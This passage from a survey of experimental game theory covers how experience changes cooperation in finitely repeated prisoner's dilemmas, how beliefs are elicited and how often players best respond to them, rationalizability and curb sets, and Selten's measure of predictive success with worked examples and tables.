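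Later studies disagreed about whether the breakdown moves earlier. In an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller, the average first defection moved from round 1.5 in the first ten-round game to round 5.5 in the last. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed that experiment and four others, and ran a new one with up to 30 games per person.

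They found that experience changes play in two ways at once. Beginners often defect, return to cooperation and defect again. With practice they settle on threshold strategies, cooperating until a chosen round as long as the other player does, and defecting from then on. In the new experiment, 60 per cent of play fitted such a strategy in the first game and 85 per cent in the last. This shift removes many stray early defections, so the average round of first defection can move later even as the chosen round moves earlier. In the treatment with the most cooperation, among pairs that cooperated in the first round, the most common round for cooperation to break down came about one round earlier for every ten games played.

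The basin of attraction also helps to predict cooperation in games of fixed length. In the new experiment, mutual cooperation paid 51 and mutual defection 39. A lone defector and the lone cooperator got 87 and 5 in the "difficult" version and 63 and 22 in the "easy" one. In the difficult version with four rounds, two Grim players earn 4 × 51 = 204 each, and a player who always defects against Grim earns 87 + 3 × 39 = 204. Grim therefore never does better than always defecting, and the basin is 100 per cent. These are the results for the four treatments:

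| Version | Rounds | Basin of always defect | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult | 8 | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy | 4 | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy | 8 | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

An experiment by Embrey and colleagues suggests that people cooperate more in longer games mainly because more rounds make mutual cooperation worth more, while a cooperator who meets a defector still loses only once. They chose the payoffs so that the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game have the same basin, and first-round cooperation in the two did not differ significantly. Many researchers had assumed that length matters because backward induction takes more steps in longer games.

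Cooperation can unravel very slowly. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated 1,000 games. In three treatments, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent. In the easy eight-round game it kept declining, but first-round cooperation could stay above 80 per cent even after long experience. Equilibrium may therefore describe where play is heading, yet predict behaviour poorly over as many games as people are likely to play.

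### Which strategies players use

Researchers cannot read a strategy directly from someone's choices. Two Grim players cooperate throughout, just as two people who always cooperate would. So do two players using tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous choice. The three strategies lead to different choices only after a defection.

Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore estimate how common each strategy is in a whole group. They list candidate strategies and assume that each subject sticks to one of them but sometimes makes a mistake. They then find the shares and the error rate that make the observed choices most likely. If the list omits a popular strategy, the method assigns its share to the most similar one on the list.

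They have also asked subjects to state a strategy. These are the percentages for two of the payoffs above, from a 2015 study reported in their survey. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then plays tit-for-tat.

| Payoff from mutual cooperation | Continuation probability | Always defect | Grim | Tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
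| 32 | 1/2 | 53 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 0 |
| 32 | 3/4 | 47 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 48 | 1/2 | 25 | 36 | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| 48 | 3/4 | 12 | 35 | 30 | 0 | 8 |

Always defect, Grim and tit-for-tat together account for the majority of strategies in most treatments of the studies they surveyed. Conditional strategies such as Grim and tit-for-tat are much more common than unconditional cooperation, so people who cooperate mostly punish defection, as the theory requires. The balance between Grim and tit-for-tat is less certain. For the treatment in the last row, estimates from the choices in the 2011 experiment gave 55 per cent tit-for-tat and 2 per cent Grim, perhaps because the two are hard to tell apart in a group that rarely defects.

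Subgame perfection has trouble explaining why many people play tit-for-tat. Suppose two players use it with the first payoff table and δ = 3/4, and one of them defects by mistake. If the other retaliates, as tit-for-tat requires, they take turns defecting, and the player who retaliates earns 50, 12, 50, 12 and so on, about 135 in expectation. Ignoring the mistake would restore cooperation and earn that player 160. The threat to retaliate is therefore not credible, like the incumbent's threat to fight in the chain-store game.

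Yves Breitmoser argued in 2015 that most experienced subjects instead randomise after the first round. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that, from the fifth repeated game on, the five strategies in the table exactly match 84 per cent of play in games that lasted more than one round.

People can choose the same strategy for different reasons. Someone may always defect because they expect others to pick strategies at random, or because they expect others to defect, and only their stated beliefs distinguish the two. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) had 394 students at Purdue University play 25 repeated games with Dal Bó and Fréchette's payoffs and δ = 3/4. The students chose one of ten strategies before each game, and in the first and last games they also estimated how many others would choose each strategy.

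Gill and Rosokha applied level-k reasoning to whole strategies. A level-1 player expects the ten strategies to be equally common and chooses a good reply, while a level-2 player expects only strategies that a level-1 player would choose. The number of students in groups with roughly uniform beliefs fell from 187 at the start to 113 at the end. The share who fitted only level 1 fell from 15 to 8 per cent, and the share who fitted only level 2 rose from 20 to 33 per cent. These shares depend on how much error the researchers allowed, and the researchers chose the amount that put the most people in exactly one of the two levels. Even so, 35 per cent of students in the first game and 26 per cent in the last fitted both.

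## Experiments that ask players what they expect

A choice can have more than one explanation even in a game that people play only once. In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy (2024) gave 150 students at Ohio State University the game below. Payoffs are in dollars, with the row player's first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 5 | 15, 15 |
| **Down** | 5, 10 | 1, 1 |

Up pays the row player more than Down whatever the column player does, and all 75 row players chose it. The column player's best response to Up is Right, but 19 of the 75 column players chose Left. Left has the higher expected payoff only if the probability of Up is below 9/19, or about 47 per cent. These players may have expected the row player to choose Down more than half the time, or they may have expected Up and failed to respond to it. Healy had asked them what they expected, and 15 of the 18 whose answers he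 could use should have chosen Right, given their own stated beliefs and preferences.

### How experimenters pay for beliefs

Most experimenters ask for beliefs as percentage chances and pay for accuracy. A common method is the binarized scoring rule, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui described in 2013. The player's report and the opponent's choice determine the player's chance of winning a fixed prize. If the opponent can choose Up or Down, a player who reports a probability *r* of Up wins with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the opponent chooses Up and 1 − *r*² if the opponent chooses Down.

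Suppose a player believes that the probability of Up is 70 per cent. These are the chances of winning with four different reports:

| Report | If opponent chooses Up | If opponent chooses Down | Overall, given the 70% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 78% |
| **70%** | **91%** | **51%** | **79%** |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

A player with belief *p* who reports *r* wins with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)², which is highest when *r* = *p*. Because the prize is fixed, risk-averse players have no reason to shade their reports towards 50 per cent, which they would do if the rule paid varying amounts of money. The penalty for a careless report is small, however. With a prize of 7 euros, a report that is off by 10 percentage points costs 7 cents on average.

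Subjects do not need to see the formula. Goeree and Louis had them report their belief on a slider. The computer then picked random points on it, and subjects won the prize if their report was close enough to the opponent's actual choice. If there are two random points and the player loses only when both are closer to that choice than the report, the chances of winning are exactly those given by the formula. Healy instead offered subjects a choice between a prize if the opponent chooses Up and the same prize with a stated probability, as did Friedman and Ward (2019) in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*. Subjects stated the probability at which they would switch to the second offer. Someone who thinks Up is 70 per cent likely does best by switching at 70.

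A player who earned money from both the game and the prediction could use one to insure against the other. Goeree and García-Pola therefore paid for only one of the two in each round, picked at random. According to *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025), Nyarko and Schotter (2002) noted the further problem that players may try to coordinate on choices that are easy to predict.

### Whether asking changes play

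Asking players what they expect may make them think harder about their opponent. Friedman and Ward had students play a set of matching-pennies games twice, first without belief questions and then with them. The row players, whose payoffs were asymmetric, chose differently once the questions began, while the column players, whose payoffs were symmetric, did not change significantly. In a control group that never answered belief questions, neither the row players nor the column players changed their choices. Rutstrom and Wilcox, in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, also found that the questions affected only players with strongly asymmetric payoffs, and only in early rounds.

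Healy repeated his games without the questions and found one significant difference in ten comparisons. He argues that questions should make people more consistent, so his experiment if anything understates how often people act against their beliefs, but the results of two of his games suggest the opposite. In the game above, 25 per cent of column players chose Left when he asked for beliefs and 7 per cent when he did not. That difference is not significant after his correction for multiple tests, but it is large enough to make the 25 per cent an unreliable estimate of how people play without the questions. The significant difference came from a coordination game in which row players chose the strategy for their preferred equilibrium more often when he asked questions.

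### How often people best respond

*Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* by Wolff and Folli lists the rates at which subjects in earlier experiments best responded to their stated beliefs. In five studies of three-by-three games, the rates lie between 52 and 69 per cent, where random choice would give 33. In three studies of two-by-two games, they are 57, 75 and 89 per cent, where random choice would give 50. People therefore respond to their beliefs, but they fail to do so far too often for occasional slips to be the explanation.

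The lowest best-response rate for three-by-three games comes from Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*. Their subjects played 14 such games and stated beliefs about their opponents' choices, but failed to best respond to those beliefs in almost half the games. The best-response rate rose from 52 to 59 per cent when subjects stated their beliefs before choosing.

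Roughly, subjects chose as if their opponents picked at random, but predicted that their opponents would best respond to random play. In the 11–20 game, this would mean asking for 19, the best reply to a random request, while predicting that the opponent will also ask for 19, even though the best reply to 19 is 18. In level-k terms, people would be acting at level 1 and stating the beliefs of level 2. *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* reports a statistical test that allows for noise in both tasks and still rejects the hypothesis that choices and stated beliefs are consistent. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker conclude that people see a game differently when they predict than when they play. If so, the best-response rate does not measure how well people optimise.

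### Noise in choices and noise in beliefs

In quantal response equilibrium, choices are noisy but beliefs are not. Friedman and Ward examined whether beliefs are noisy too. They used Ochs's matching pennies with every payoff multiplied by 20, so that the large prize was 80, and five variants with a large prize of 40, 10, 5, 2 or 1. In the second part of the experiment, 110 students faced each game five times. Each time, they estimated the probability that a player from the first part had made a particular choice, and then made their own. They got no feedback, and the choices they were predicting had already been made, so they had no new information that could change their minds.

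Even so, a person's highest and lowest estimates for the same game differed by an average of 25 percentage points among row players and 21 among column players. Beliefs varied even more from person to person. Before the first of Gill and Rosokha's repeated games, for example, one group of 56 students gave all ten strategies the same probability, while a group of 13 put the probability of always defect at 75 per cent.

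Row players best responded to their stated beliefs 64 per cent of the time and column players 85 per cent. To separate the effects of noisy beliefs and noisy choices, Friedman and Ward predicted each person's choice frequencies in two ways. One prediction replaced the person's five beliefs with their median and allowed for errors in choice. The other kept all five beliefs and assumed the person always best responded to each.

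| Average prediction error, in percentage points | Row players | Column players |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only in choices | 11 | 13 |
| Noise only in beliefs | 11 | 16 |
| Random choice | 36 | 41 |

Four column players, who chose the worse option almost every time, account for the difference between 13 and 16. Without them, the two predictions are about equally good for both roles. Either kind of noise alone can explain most of the behaviour, so choice data would not reveal which one produced it.

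Whether the noise is in players' beliefs or in their choices matters for predicting play in other games. Suppose players choose the better of two options only 60 per cent of the time because they are unsure what the opponent will do. Quantal response equilibrium attributes this to careless choice, so it predicts 60 per cent again in a game with the same payoff difference where the better option is dominant. In fact, people seldom pick dominated options. Allowing for both kinds of noise avoids this mistake but rules out far fewer outcomes. With Ochs's payoffs, regular QRE allows 15 per cent of all possible combinations of choice frequencies, and the model with both kinds of noise allows 51 per cent.

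Because Friedman and Ward had data on both beliefs and choices, they could test the model's assumptions separately. Beliefs moved in the right direction from game to game, with one exception, and row players' beliefs were accurate on average. Column players exaggerated the difference between games. They overwhelmingly expected Up when its prize was large and Down when that prize was small, although row players chose Up and Down in fairly even proportions in every game. Nash equilibrium and QRE both rule out such a bias. M equilibrium requires only that beliefs rank a player's options in the same order as the opponent's true behaviour does, so it can allow the bias if the choice column players think most likely is the one row players make most often.

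Column players also satisfied monotonicity, since at every level of belief they tended to choose the option with the higher expected payoff. A one-point change in belief changed the probability of choosing an option by between 0.4 and 1 point, even when the belief was far from the point of indifference. The evidence for row players is less clear. When the prize was 80, Up was better if the probability of Left was above 20 per cent, but row players chose Up more than half the time only if they put that probability above about 35 per cent. Friedman and Ward show that a single parameter for diminishing value of larger payoffs removes such violations in all six games. But the payoffs were chances of winning a fixed $10, so ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the diminishing value, and the data may instead show a real failure of monotonicity.

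### Measuring preferences as well as beliefs

A player's best response depends on what they want as well as what they expect. Weibull objected that in most tests of equilibrium, experimenters control only the money. Healy therefore measured preferences too. For every cell of a game, he asked subjects what chance of both players getting $20, with both getting nothing otherwise, would be as good as the payoffs in that cell. If a subject answers 40 per cent for "$5 for me and $10 for the other", that outcome has a utility of 0.4 for them. This number includes any concern for the other player and any dislike of risk.

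In his prisoner's dilemma, players got $10 each if both cooperated and $5 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $15 and the cooperator $1. Of 147 subjects, 68 per cent preferred to defect whatever the other player did. Another 20 per cent preferred to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, and just under 10 per cent preferred to cooperate in either case.

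Of the 45 players who cooperated, 24 were best responding to their own beliefs and preferences. Of the other 21, 18 had stated preferences that made defecting better whatever the other player did, so no belief could justify their choice. Healy thinks they valued the act of cooperating itself, apart from its results. He could not test this by asking people how much they valued a strategy, because paying for honest answers would sometimes mean making them play that strategy, and opponents who knew this would change their expectations.

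Some of the 18 may have misreported their preferences or made a mistake. Of the 14 people whose stated preferences made cooperating better whatever the other player did, 6 defected, which suggests that the stated preferences or the choices were quite noisy.

Social preferences played almost no part in the game with Up and Down. All 67 column players with selfish preferences thought Up likely enough to make Right the best response, but 14 of them chose Left, including some who had put the probability of Up at 100 per cent. Healy suspects they were avoiding the cell that pays $1. When other column players could see the row player's choice before making their own, 28 of 30 chose Right.

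In Healy's coordination game, the row player preferred one equilibrium and the column player the other. Given their own beliefs, 53 selfish column players would have done best to give way. Their median belief that the row player would hold out for the row player's preferred equilibrium was 90 per cent, yet 27 of them held out for their own. People who acted against their beliefs in one game were no more likely to do so in another, so Healy doubts that a single model of irrationality could explain all his results.

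Healy's centipede games support an explanation based on preferences. In one version, a player who passed risked $1 to gain $5. In 44 per cent of the three-move segments he examined, passing was better by the subjects' own utilities whatever the opponent did next, and players with such preferences passed 90 per cent of the time. In the final round nobody took the money in the first three moves. In another version, where the player who took the money got nearly all of it, passing was better in this way in only 9 per cent of segments, and 68 per cent of first movers took the money at once. Selfish players in the first version could gain by passing because many opponents would pass back. They did expect passing, but Healy found only weak evidence that this was because they thought their opponents were altruistic.

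People also tend to assume that others resemble them. In Healy's experiment, most selfish players and most altruists guessed that their opponent was the same type as them. In a prisoner's dilemma played in turns, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2011) found that subjects' beliefs about how often second movers cooperate were biased towards their own choices in that role. Most subjects still best responded to these beliefs.

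### Whether people act on the beliefs they state

A person may report a belief different from the one they act on. Friedman and Ward considered the simplest version of this objection, in which each person has a fixed belief and reports it with random error. Changes in a person's reports would then be unrelated to their choices, but in the experiment these changes predicted choices well.

Reporting error also cannot explain the column players' bias. Suppose that half of their true beliefs lie above the actual frequency of Up and half below, and that each report is equally likely to err upwards or downwards. Then at most three quarters of the reports would exceed the actual frequency, namely all those from the upper half and half of those from the lower half. When the prize was 80, far more than three quarters did.

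Wolff and Folli propose that a person has a range of possible beliefs and draws one at random whenever they need it, once to choose and again to report what they expect. If there are two options and a draw favours the wrong one with probability ε, the choice and the report agree with probability ε² + (1 − ε)². With ε = 20 per cent, they agree 68 per cent of the time, even though the person always best responds to the belief they drew when choosing.

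To test the effect of uncertainty, Wolff and Folli had 55 people in Konstanz pick one of four labelled boxes in each of 24 tasks. They won 7 euros if a randomly chosen participant in an earlier experiment had picked a different box, so the best response was the box that the other person was least likely to have picked. Before each choice, they saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier choices. On average, they assigned a probability of 25.4 per cent to the box that the other person had picked, hardly better than the 25 per cent of a blind guess.

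When a stated belief had a unique best response, subjects chose it 68 per cent of the time, and more information did not raise this rate. Wolff and Folli's explanation is that information makes people more certain when it agrees with what they already thought and less certain when it does not. They separated the cases by whether the box that a person called least likely was also the least popular in the information. Where the two matched, the fitted best-response rate rose from 74 to 81 per cent as the information increased from none to 360 choices. Where they differed, it fell from 62 to 47 per cent. Subjects were also less likely to make mistakes that would lose them more. When the gap in stated probability between the least likely box and the next widened by 10 percentage points, they were about 6 points more likely to choose the least likely box.

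The evidence for the model is mixed. Wolff and Folli devised it after seeing these results and sorted the cases using the stated beliefs they were trying to explain. In a second experiment, designed to test the model, they asked 58 people for the same belief twice, seven seconds apart, in six tasks. In at least half the tasks, 30 of them named a different box as least likely the second time. In a third experiment, they asked for beliefs before showing the information and did not find the predicted pattern, though a simulation they ran afterwards showed that the model predicts almost no effect in that design. People who said they were more certain did best respond more often. Wolff (2018) likewise found more best responses among people whose beliefs about their opponents varied less.

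Uncertainty does not explain every inconsistency. In the third experiment, Wolff and Folli excluded 30 of 110 people because in at least half the rounds they chose the box they had called most likely, which is the worst response. These people may have misunderstood the task, as may the four column players in Friedman and Ward's experiment who nearly always chose the worse option.

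## Theories that predict a set of outcomes, and how they are scored

Subjects in the belief experiments often disagreed about what an opponent would do, and some changed their own answer within seconds. Nash equilibrium rules this out because it requires every player's beliefs to be correct. In the 1980s several theorists dropped that requirement. Without it, a theory usually allows each player more than one choice and so predicts a set of outcomes.

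### What rationality alone rules out

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, starts from the fact that players choose without seeing what the others do. Rationality can therefore require only that a choice be a best response to sensible beliefs, even if they turn out to be false. A choice is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players that gives positive probability only to choices that are themselves best responses to some such belief, and so on without end. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, developed the same concept independently.

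To find the rationalizable choices in a two-player game, we delete every choice that is not a best response to any belief, then do the same with what remains, until there is nothing left to delete. This game follows Bernheim's own example, with the row player's payoff first:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **A2** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 1 |
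| **A3** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 0, 1 |
| **A4** | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 10, −1 |

1. B4 pays the column player 1 against A1, A2 or A3 and −1 against A4. Tossing a coin between B1 and B3 pays 3.5 on average against A1 or A3, 2 against A2 and 0 against A4. The coin toss is better in every case, so no belief can make B4 a best response, and we delete it.
2. A4 was a best response only because of the 10 it pays against B4. Without B4 it always pays 0, while A2 pays at least 3, so we delete A4.
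3. Nothing else goes. A1 is the best response to B3, B3 to A3, A3 to B1 and B1 to A1, while A2 and B2 are best responses to each other.

Each player has three rationalizable choices, but the only Nash equilibrium is A2 against B2, which gives each player 3. Bernheim notes that if both players used only their first and third choices and outguessed each other equally often, they would average 3.5 each.

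Bernheim admits that the set of rationalizable strategies is often too large to be useful. In a game suggested by Mark Machina, two players each name a positive whole number, and the one with the lower number wins. The only sensible choice is 1, but every number is rationalizable. Naming 7 is a best response to 9, naming 9 is a best response to 11, and so on.

### Sets closed under best response

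In *Strategy subsets closed under rational behavior*, Basu and Weibull (1991) consider players who talk before a game. Instead of agreeing on a single choice for each player, they could agree to stay within a block, which is a list of allowed choices for each player. A block is a curb set (short for "closed under rational behavior") if it contains every best response to every belief that the others will stay inside it. A player who expects the others to keep such an agreement has no reason to leave the block. The block containing every choice in the game is always a curb set, so the informative curb sets are the smallest ones.

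In the table above, A2 and B2 form a curb set, since each is the only best response to the other. The block of A1 and A3 against B1 and B3, in which Bernheim's players average 3.5, is not a curb set, because a row player who thinks B1 and B3 are equally likely expects 3.5 from A1 or A3 but 5 from A2. Adding A2 and B2 makes the block a curb set, which is also the set of rationalizable choices. In general, the rationalizable set is the largest block that consists exactly of its own best responses, and the minimal curb sets are the smallest such blocks.

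Curb sets can be wider than Nash equilibrium, as in another of Basu and Weibull's games:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Middle** | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 2 | 0, 3 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses Top with probability 2/3 and Middle with probability 1/3, but never Bottom, and the column player chooses Left with probability 1/4. The row player's best response is Middle if the chance of Left is below 1/4, Top if it is between 1/4 and 1/3, and Bottom if it is higher. A small rise in the row player's estimate of that chance therefore makes Bottom the best choice, so the only curb set is the whole game. Friedman and Ward found that one person's estimates for the same game typically varied by more than 20 percentage points, far more than the 8 points that separate Middle from Bottom here.

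Basu and Weibull proved that every finite game has a minimal curb set and that every curb set contains at least one Nash equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. Some equilibria, including some that pass Selten's trembling-hand test, lie outside every minimal curb set.

### Other concepts that predict sets

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed stable sets in 1986. These are sets of Nash equilibria that narrow Nash's prediction. Kohlberg and Mertens argued that such refinements should follow from principles of individual decision-making. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) gives three such principles. A solution must include an equilibrium that respects backward induction, and it must not change when strategically irrelevant choices or irrelevant players are added. In almost all games played in turns, any theory that satisfies these principles must choose among the stable outcomes.

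Milchtaich's *Polyequilibrium* defines a block as a polyequilibrium if, for every choice outside it, the player has one inside that does at least as well whatever the others choose within the block. The aim is to justify general statements about a game. In one of Basu and Weibull's examples, the only equilibrium in definite choices gives each player 1, but a separate block always gives one player 2 and the other 3. That block supports the prediction that both players get at least 2, but not a prediction of which choices they make.

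Other concepts describe social conventions. *Tenable strategy blocks and settled equilibria* (Myerson and Weibull, 2012) defines blocks of strategies that people would keep to if others usually did. *Solid outcomes in finite games* (Ritzberger, Weibull and Wikman, 2025) uses related blocks to define solid outcomes, a refinement of Nash equilibrium that does not depend on whether the game is written as a table or as a sequence of moves, or on whether it includes dominated choices.

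### Whether play stays inside the sets

Most of the evidence comes from games that experimenters ran for other reasons, and in many of these the predicted sets are so large that no choice could contradict them. In the 11–20 game, each request is the best response to the one above it, and 20 is the best response to 11, so every request is rationalizable and the only curb set contains them all. The sets also include every action in Ochs's matching pennies and in Selten and Chmura's twelve games. Even in the centipede game, passing at the last move is rationalizable, because a player who is certain that the opponent will take at the first move loses nothing by planning to pass later.

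In the traveller's dilemma, the predicted sets are small and fail badly. Claiming 300 is never a best response. Claiming 299 does better if the opponent might claim 299 or 300, and otherwise matching the opponent's highest possible claim does better. Once 300 is ruled out, the same argument rules out 299, then 298, and so on until only 180 is left. Yet most of Goeree and Holt's subjects claimed 300 when the penalty was small. Claiming 300 instead of 299 never cost them more than 5 cents.

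Healy's game with Up and Down needs only two deletions, Down and then Left. No row player chose Down, but some column players chose Left. People therefore seem to respect the first deletion much more reliably than later ones, as Crawford's review of first-time play also suggests.

Experience might bring people into the sets. Bernheim proved that if every player best responds to the others' previous choices, play ends up among the rationalizable choices wherever it begins, which is not true of Nash equilibrium. But experience did not have this effect in the traveller's dilemma, where claims stayed high under small penalties even after practice. Chen and Gazzale (2004) studied games with strategic complementarities, in which a higher choice by one player makes a higher choice more attractive to the others. In theory, many kinds of learning in these games lead to the equilibria at the edges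 of the set that repeated deletion leaves. Subjects converged about as well when the complementarity was slightly too weak for the theory to apply as when it was just strong enough.

In *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) tested the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, players receive private signals that may be related, and no player can gain by ignoring theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the signals are unrelated. The experimenters gave no signals, but in a game resembling rock-paper-scissors, average play came close to a correlated equilibrium that paid more than the only Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, play was close to a Nash equilibrium in some treatments and collusive in others.

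### Subtracting the size of the prediction

A theory that allows every outcome is never wrong, but it predicts nothing. Hildebrand, Laing and Rosenthal (1980), in *Prediction Analysis of Economic Models*, made this point about economics generally, where many theories predict sets of outcomes. They proposed judging a prediction by how much it reduces errors relative to a benchmark.

Selten and Krischker introduced the measure that experimenters now use most often in 1983, to compare theories of how people bargain over what a coalition earns. Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, analyses it, and a published version followed in 1991. The measure is

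*m* = *r* − *a*,

where *r* is the hit rate, the share of observations inside the predicted set, and *a* is the area, the set's share of all possible outcomes. A theory that picks its outcomes at random scores zero on average, and the highest possible score is close to 1.

Selten compared this with two alternatives, *r*/*a* and (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). The second is the proportional reduction in errors if the benchmark is an outcome drawn at random. Suppose that a game has 100 possible outcomes and that four invented theories allow between 1 and 99 of them:

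| Outcomes allowed | Hit rate | *r* − *a* | *r*/*a* | (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.07 | **8.0** | 0.07 |
| 10 | 50% | **0.40** | 5.0 | 0.44 |
| 60 | 90% | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 99 | 100% | 0.01 | 1.01 | **1.00** |

The ratio *r*/*a* favours a theory that is wrong 92 per cent of the time, because it measures how common the predicted outcomes are on average. Adding a less common outcome to a set that contains only the most common one therefore lowers the score. The other alternative depends on how common the excluded outcomes are, so it is highest for a theory that excludes only the rarest. With *r* − *a*, adding an outcome to the set raises *r* by that outcome's frequency and *a* by 1/100. The score is therefore highest for a theory that predicts exactly the outcomes that occur more often than the average of 1/100.

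Selten also derived the measure from axioms:

- **Monotonicity.** The score rises with the hit rate and falls with the area.
- **Equal treatment of trivial theories.** A theory that allows everything scores the same as one that allows nothing.
- **Aggregation.** The score for two pooled experiments is the average of their separate scores, weighted by size.

The third axiom forces the score to have the form *c* + *x* × *r* + *y* × *a*. The second makes the score at *r* = *a* = 1 equal to the score at *r* = *a* = 0, so *y* = −*x*, and the first requires *x* to be positive. Every measure that satisfies the axioms is therefore *r* − *a* on a different scale. The ratio *r*/*a* fails the third axiom. If two experiments of equal size both have a hit rate of 0.5, with areas of 0.5 and 0.1, their ratios are 1 and 5 and average 3, but the pooled ratio is 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. Selten gave a second derivation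 that replaces the third axiom with continuity and the requirement that comparisons depend only on differences in *r* and in *a*.

The aggregation axiom is convenient for experimenters, but those who do not need to average scores across experiments have less reason to accept it. The penalty for the size of the predicted set is harder to dispute. In Ochs's game, regular quantal response equilibrium covers 15 per cent of the possible combinations and contains three of the four blocks of data, so it scores 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60. Rationalizability contains all four blocks but covers every combination, so it scores zero, as does the folk theorem where it allows any amount of cooperation. Nash equilibrium also scores zero, because it has no area and contains none of the blocks.

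### Testing whether level-k is merely permissive

A model with several levels of reasoning might fit well only because almost any choice matches the prediction of some level. Rojo Arjona, Fragiadakis and Kovaliukaite (2019), in *The Predictive Success of Theories of Strategic Thinking*, used Selten's measure to check this. They began with a problem in how researchers usually apply the measure.

Suppose people make two decisions, each a number from 1 to 10, and a theory predicts 6 and then 3. Half choose 6 but not 3, and the other half choose 3 but not 6. In each decision the theory has a hit rate of 0.5 and an area of 0.1, so its average score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, although nobody made both predicted choices. If an outcome is instead a person's pair of choices, the hit rate is 0, the area is 1/100 and the score is −0.01.

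They applied the stricter count to 40 people who had played 11 variants of the 11–20 game without feedback. Each player named a number from 1 to a maximum, which was between 14 and 32 depending on the game, and earned that many points. Naming a number exactly 3 below the opponent's (4 in some games) earned a large bonus, and matching the opponent's number earned a smaller one. When the maximum is 14, a level-1 player names 11 and a level-2 player names 8. They also tested the cognitive hierarchy and a general model that lets each player hold any belief about the mix of lower levels. In the game with a maximum of 14, the general model allows 11, 8, 5 and 2.

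When each game is scored separately, all three models allow the same numbers and score 0.58, while equilibrium scores −0.052. Under the stricter count, a person fit a model only if they kept the same level and beliefs in all 11 games. The areas are estimates from 100,000 randomly generated sequences, out of about 457 trillion possible sequences.

| | People who fit exactly | People who fit if each choice may lose up to 10% of the best payoff | Area with the 10% allowance |
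|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 10% | 30% | 0.18% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 2.5% | 12.5% | about 0 |
| Level-k | 2.5% | 2.5% | about 0 |
| Equilibrium | 0% | 0% | about 0 |

The areas are too small for permissiveness to explain the models' success. But level-k fits only one person in 40, so most of its success in the individual games must have come from people who did not follow one level consistently. The exact test is harsh, though, because someone who follows a theory but slips in one choice out of ten has only a 31 per cent chance of completing 11 games without a slip. The results are stronger evidence that people change levels or beliefs between games than that they do not reason in steps.

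Rojo Arjona and colleagues also show why the number of parameters in a model is a poor measure of the range of outcomes it allows. In the guessing game, level-k predicts a few exact numbers, such as 33 and 22. The cognitive hierarchy model has one parameter, τ, but as τ changes, a two-step player's predicted guess can fall almost anywhere between 22 and 33.

### The score as bits saved

Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, judges a theory by how briefly it lets someone record the data. If all eight outcomes of an experiment are equally likely, recording each observation takes 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers identify one outcome in eight. A good theory predicts which outcomes are common, so those outcomes can be given shorter codes and the average falls below 3 bits.

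Cueva turns a theory that allows *A* of *I* outcomes into such a code and measures the proportion of bits it saves:

*g* = *r* − log(*A*′) / log(*I*), where *A*′ = *A* + (*I* − *A*)/*I*.

The added term in *A*′ allows for misses. Selten's measure subtracts *A*/*I* instead, so the two scores treat hits identically but penalize the size of the predicted set differently. For a theory that allows three outcomes out of eight, *A*′ is 3.625. The theory must be right more than 62 per cent of the time to save any bits, but more than 37.5 per cent of the time to get a positive score from Selten's measure.

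Cueva applied both scores to a prisoner's dilemma played in turns. Each of 96 people stated what they would do as first mover, and as second mover after cooperation and after defection, which gives eight possible plans. In the last column, each theory includes logit errors, as in quantal response equilibrium.

| Theory of what people want | Plans allowed | Hit rate | *r* − *a* | Bits saved | Bits saved, with errors |
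|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own money | 1 | 13.5% | 0.010 | −16.7% | −5.5% |
| Altruism | 3 | 21.9% | −0.156 | −40.1% | −24.4% |
| To act as they would want everyone to act | 3 | 55.2% | 0.177 | −6.7% | 10.7% |
| Fairness, as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula | 3 | 50.0% | 0.125 | −11.9% | −4.0% |
| More weight on others when ahead than when behind | 4 | 56.2% | 0.062 | −16.1% | 0.2% |

Both measures rank the moral theory in the third row first, but its code needs 3.20 bits per person, more than the 3 bits needed without any theory. This is partly because Cueva's code gives the three allowed plans a combined probability of 83 per cent, although only 55 per cent of people chose them. A code that used the observed 55 per cent would need about 2.9 bits, so the theory does contain some information. Its lead over the fairness theory is uncertain, since 40 people fit only the moral theory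 and 35 fit only the fairness theory.

### What the area leaves out

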